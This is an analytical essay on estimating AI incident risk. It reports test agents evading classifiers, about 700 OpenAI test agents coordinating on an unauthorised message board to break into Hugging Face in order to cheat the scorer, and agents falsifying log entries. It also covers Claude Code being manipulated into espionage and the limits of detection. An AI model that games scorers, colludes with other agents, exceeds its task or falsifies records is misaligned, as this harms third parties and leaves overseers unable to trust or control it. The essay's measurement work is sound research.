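Multiplying such a reduction by the share of attacks that normally get past the classifiers could underestimate the rate, because agents that ignore the instructions may also be unusually good at evading the classifiers. Similarly, the two safeguards in the section on probability theory failed on the same hard prompts.

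Ordinary tasks are also rarely as hard as AISI's, and few involve hacking. A company that uses the 8.2% figure to predict how often its office assistant will attack someone would probably greatly overestimate the risk per task. It could still see many incidents if it ran enough tasks.

The runs also provide a little evidence about P(harm | C, T). None of the 10 affected runs caused known harm, but if the runs were independent, a 26% rate of harm would still produce no cases in 10 runs about 5% of the time. AISI believes several attempts nearly succeeded and failed because people were vigilant, so the absence of harm is only weak evidence that more capable agents would cause none.

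### Hundreds of agents that joined one attack

Later agents in AISI's tests used what earlier ones had left behind. In a larger incident the same month, agents recruited each other. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

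Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

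The share of agents that joined the attack varies widely with the group we count. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, those 700 agents were at most 3.5% of the total. About 58% of the agents that used the message board at any time joined, as did over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

At least 480 of those 533 agents took part, but we would expect about 19 if each had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%.

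Part of the gap comes from common causes. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Agents with unsolved tasks searched more widely for ways to cheat, and many of them found the board that way. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, whose training had encouraged persistence and cooperation between agents.

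These common causes could have made the agents behave alike without any contact, but the timing suggests that contact mattered too. According to METR, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's servers. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to join.

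Contact also made the agents more capable. METR believes the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A test of one isolated agent would have missed this added capability, so an estimate of C for agents that can communicate has to include what they can do together. The same messages spread both methods of attack and reasons for attacking, which makes capability and triggering positively dependent.

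### Why one episode cannot measure a correlation

The Hugging Face attack shows how one agent's action can trigger hundreds of others, but estimating how strong the dependence between agents usually is requires comparing many groups of agents, including groups in which nothing happened.

Suppose a developer runs agents in batches of 1,000. In some batches, the agents find a way to communicate, and 70% of them then join an attack. In the other batches, none do.

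| Share of batches in which agents communicate | Average chance that an agent attacks | Correlation between two agents in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.70 |

A batch with 700 attackers looks the same in every row. In the first row, the agents act independently, so learning that one attacked doesn't change the probability that the others did. In the last row, an attack by one agent means the batch is one of the rare ones in which most agents attack. We know about the Hugging Face batch because of the attack, so we can't use it to estimate how common such batches are. If we had picked it at random, finding 700 attackers in it would favour the first row.

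OpenAI reports that agents began leaving each other messages during training in May and did so again in a June evaluation. These earlier episodes make it unlikely that the July incident was a freak event. But they are not independent evidence, because the research model was in training while agents were already communicating this way, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced such behaviour. Estimating the first column of the table would require a count of similar batches in which agents did not communicate. METR's agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

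### Misuse reports and the GTG-1002 campaign

Opportunities for misuse are harder to count because they include cases in which someone considered an attack and did nothing. Developers see only their own users and recognise only some of the attackers among them.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code, a coding agent, into trying to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic says the attempts succeeded in "a small number of cases".

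If that means three out of thirty, the success rate was 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. But one group made all thirty attempts with the same tool, so the attempts are weaker evidence than thirty by separate attackers. The rate also measures success once an attack is under way, so it belongs mainly in P(harm | C, T).

We can learn different things about triggering from the case depending on how we define T. If T is the event that at least one group gets Claude Code to help with such a campaign in 2025, then T happened. To estimate the probability that any particular group would do so, we also need to know how many groups had the motive and skill, how many preferred other tools, and how many gave up when the model refused.

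A longer list of cases doesn't supply these numbers. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, links its entry for Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) to the company's September 2026 misuse report, for which it lists 37 codes like GTG-1002. The first report was about a single campaign, and the later one has a much broader title, *Countering misuse of AI*, so the increase from one code to 37 doesn't mean misuse rose 37-fold.

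Safeguards change between reports too. The Hacker News (2025) reported that after GTG-1002, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and added defences to flag similar attacks. Suppose 400 groups try to misuse a model in one year and the developer detects 5% of them, or 20 cases. The next year, only 300 groups try, but better monitoring detects 12%, or 36 cases. Reported cases have risen by 80%, although attempts have fallen by a quarter.

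### Cases that nobody noticed or disclosed

Some of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found its incidents in July only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search its records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June, staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

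Agents can also corrupt the records that investigators rely on. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some entries, so that the log showed a different action from the one taken. The falsifications it found were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Its researchers also had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents made mistakes.

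Companies then choose what to publish. OpenAI let METR see over a thousand unredacted records but withheld some figures from the published account, which gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands". METR says it also considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

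Disclosures can also cluster when the incidents do not. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July, Anthropic followed on 30 July, and AISI's report was public by 4 August. Anthropic's incidents had begun three months earlier, and OpenAI's announcement determined when Anthropic disclosed them. Counting announcements would therefore make the incidents seem closer together than they were.

One way to estimate the number of undetected attackers is to compare two lists of detected ones. Suppose a developer's monitoring identifies 36 attackers in a year, outside investigators also identify 36, and 18 names appear on both lists. The developer caught half of the attackers the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all attackers, there were 72 in total.

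This method assumes the two lists are independent, but they probably aren't, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to catch. The same lists could come from 50 careless attackers, of whom each side catches 60%, and 150 careful ones, of whom each side catches 4%. The true total would be 200, nearly three times the estimate. Searching old records for methods that the original monitoring could not recognise, as Anthropic did in July, might find more of the careful attackers than a third list of the careless ones would.
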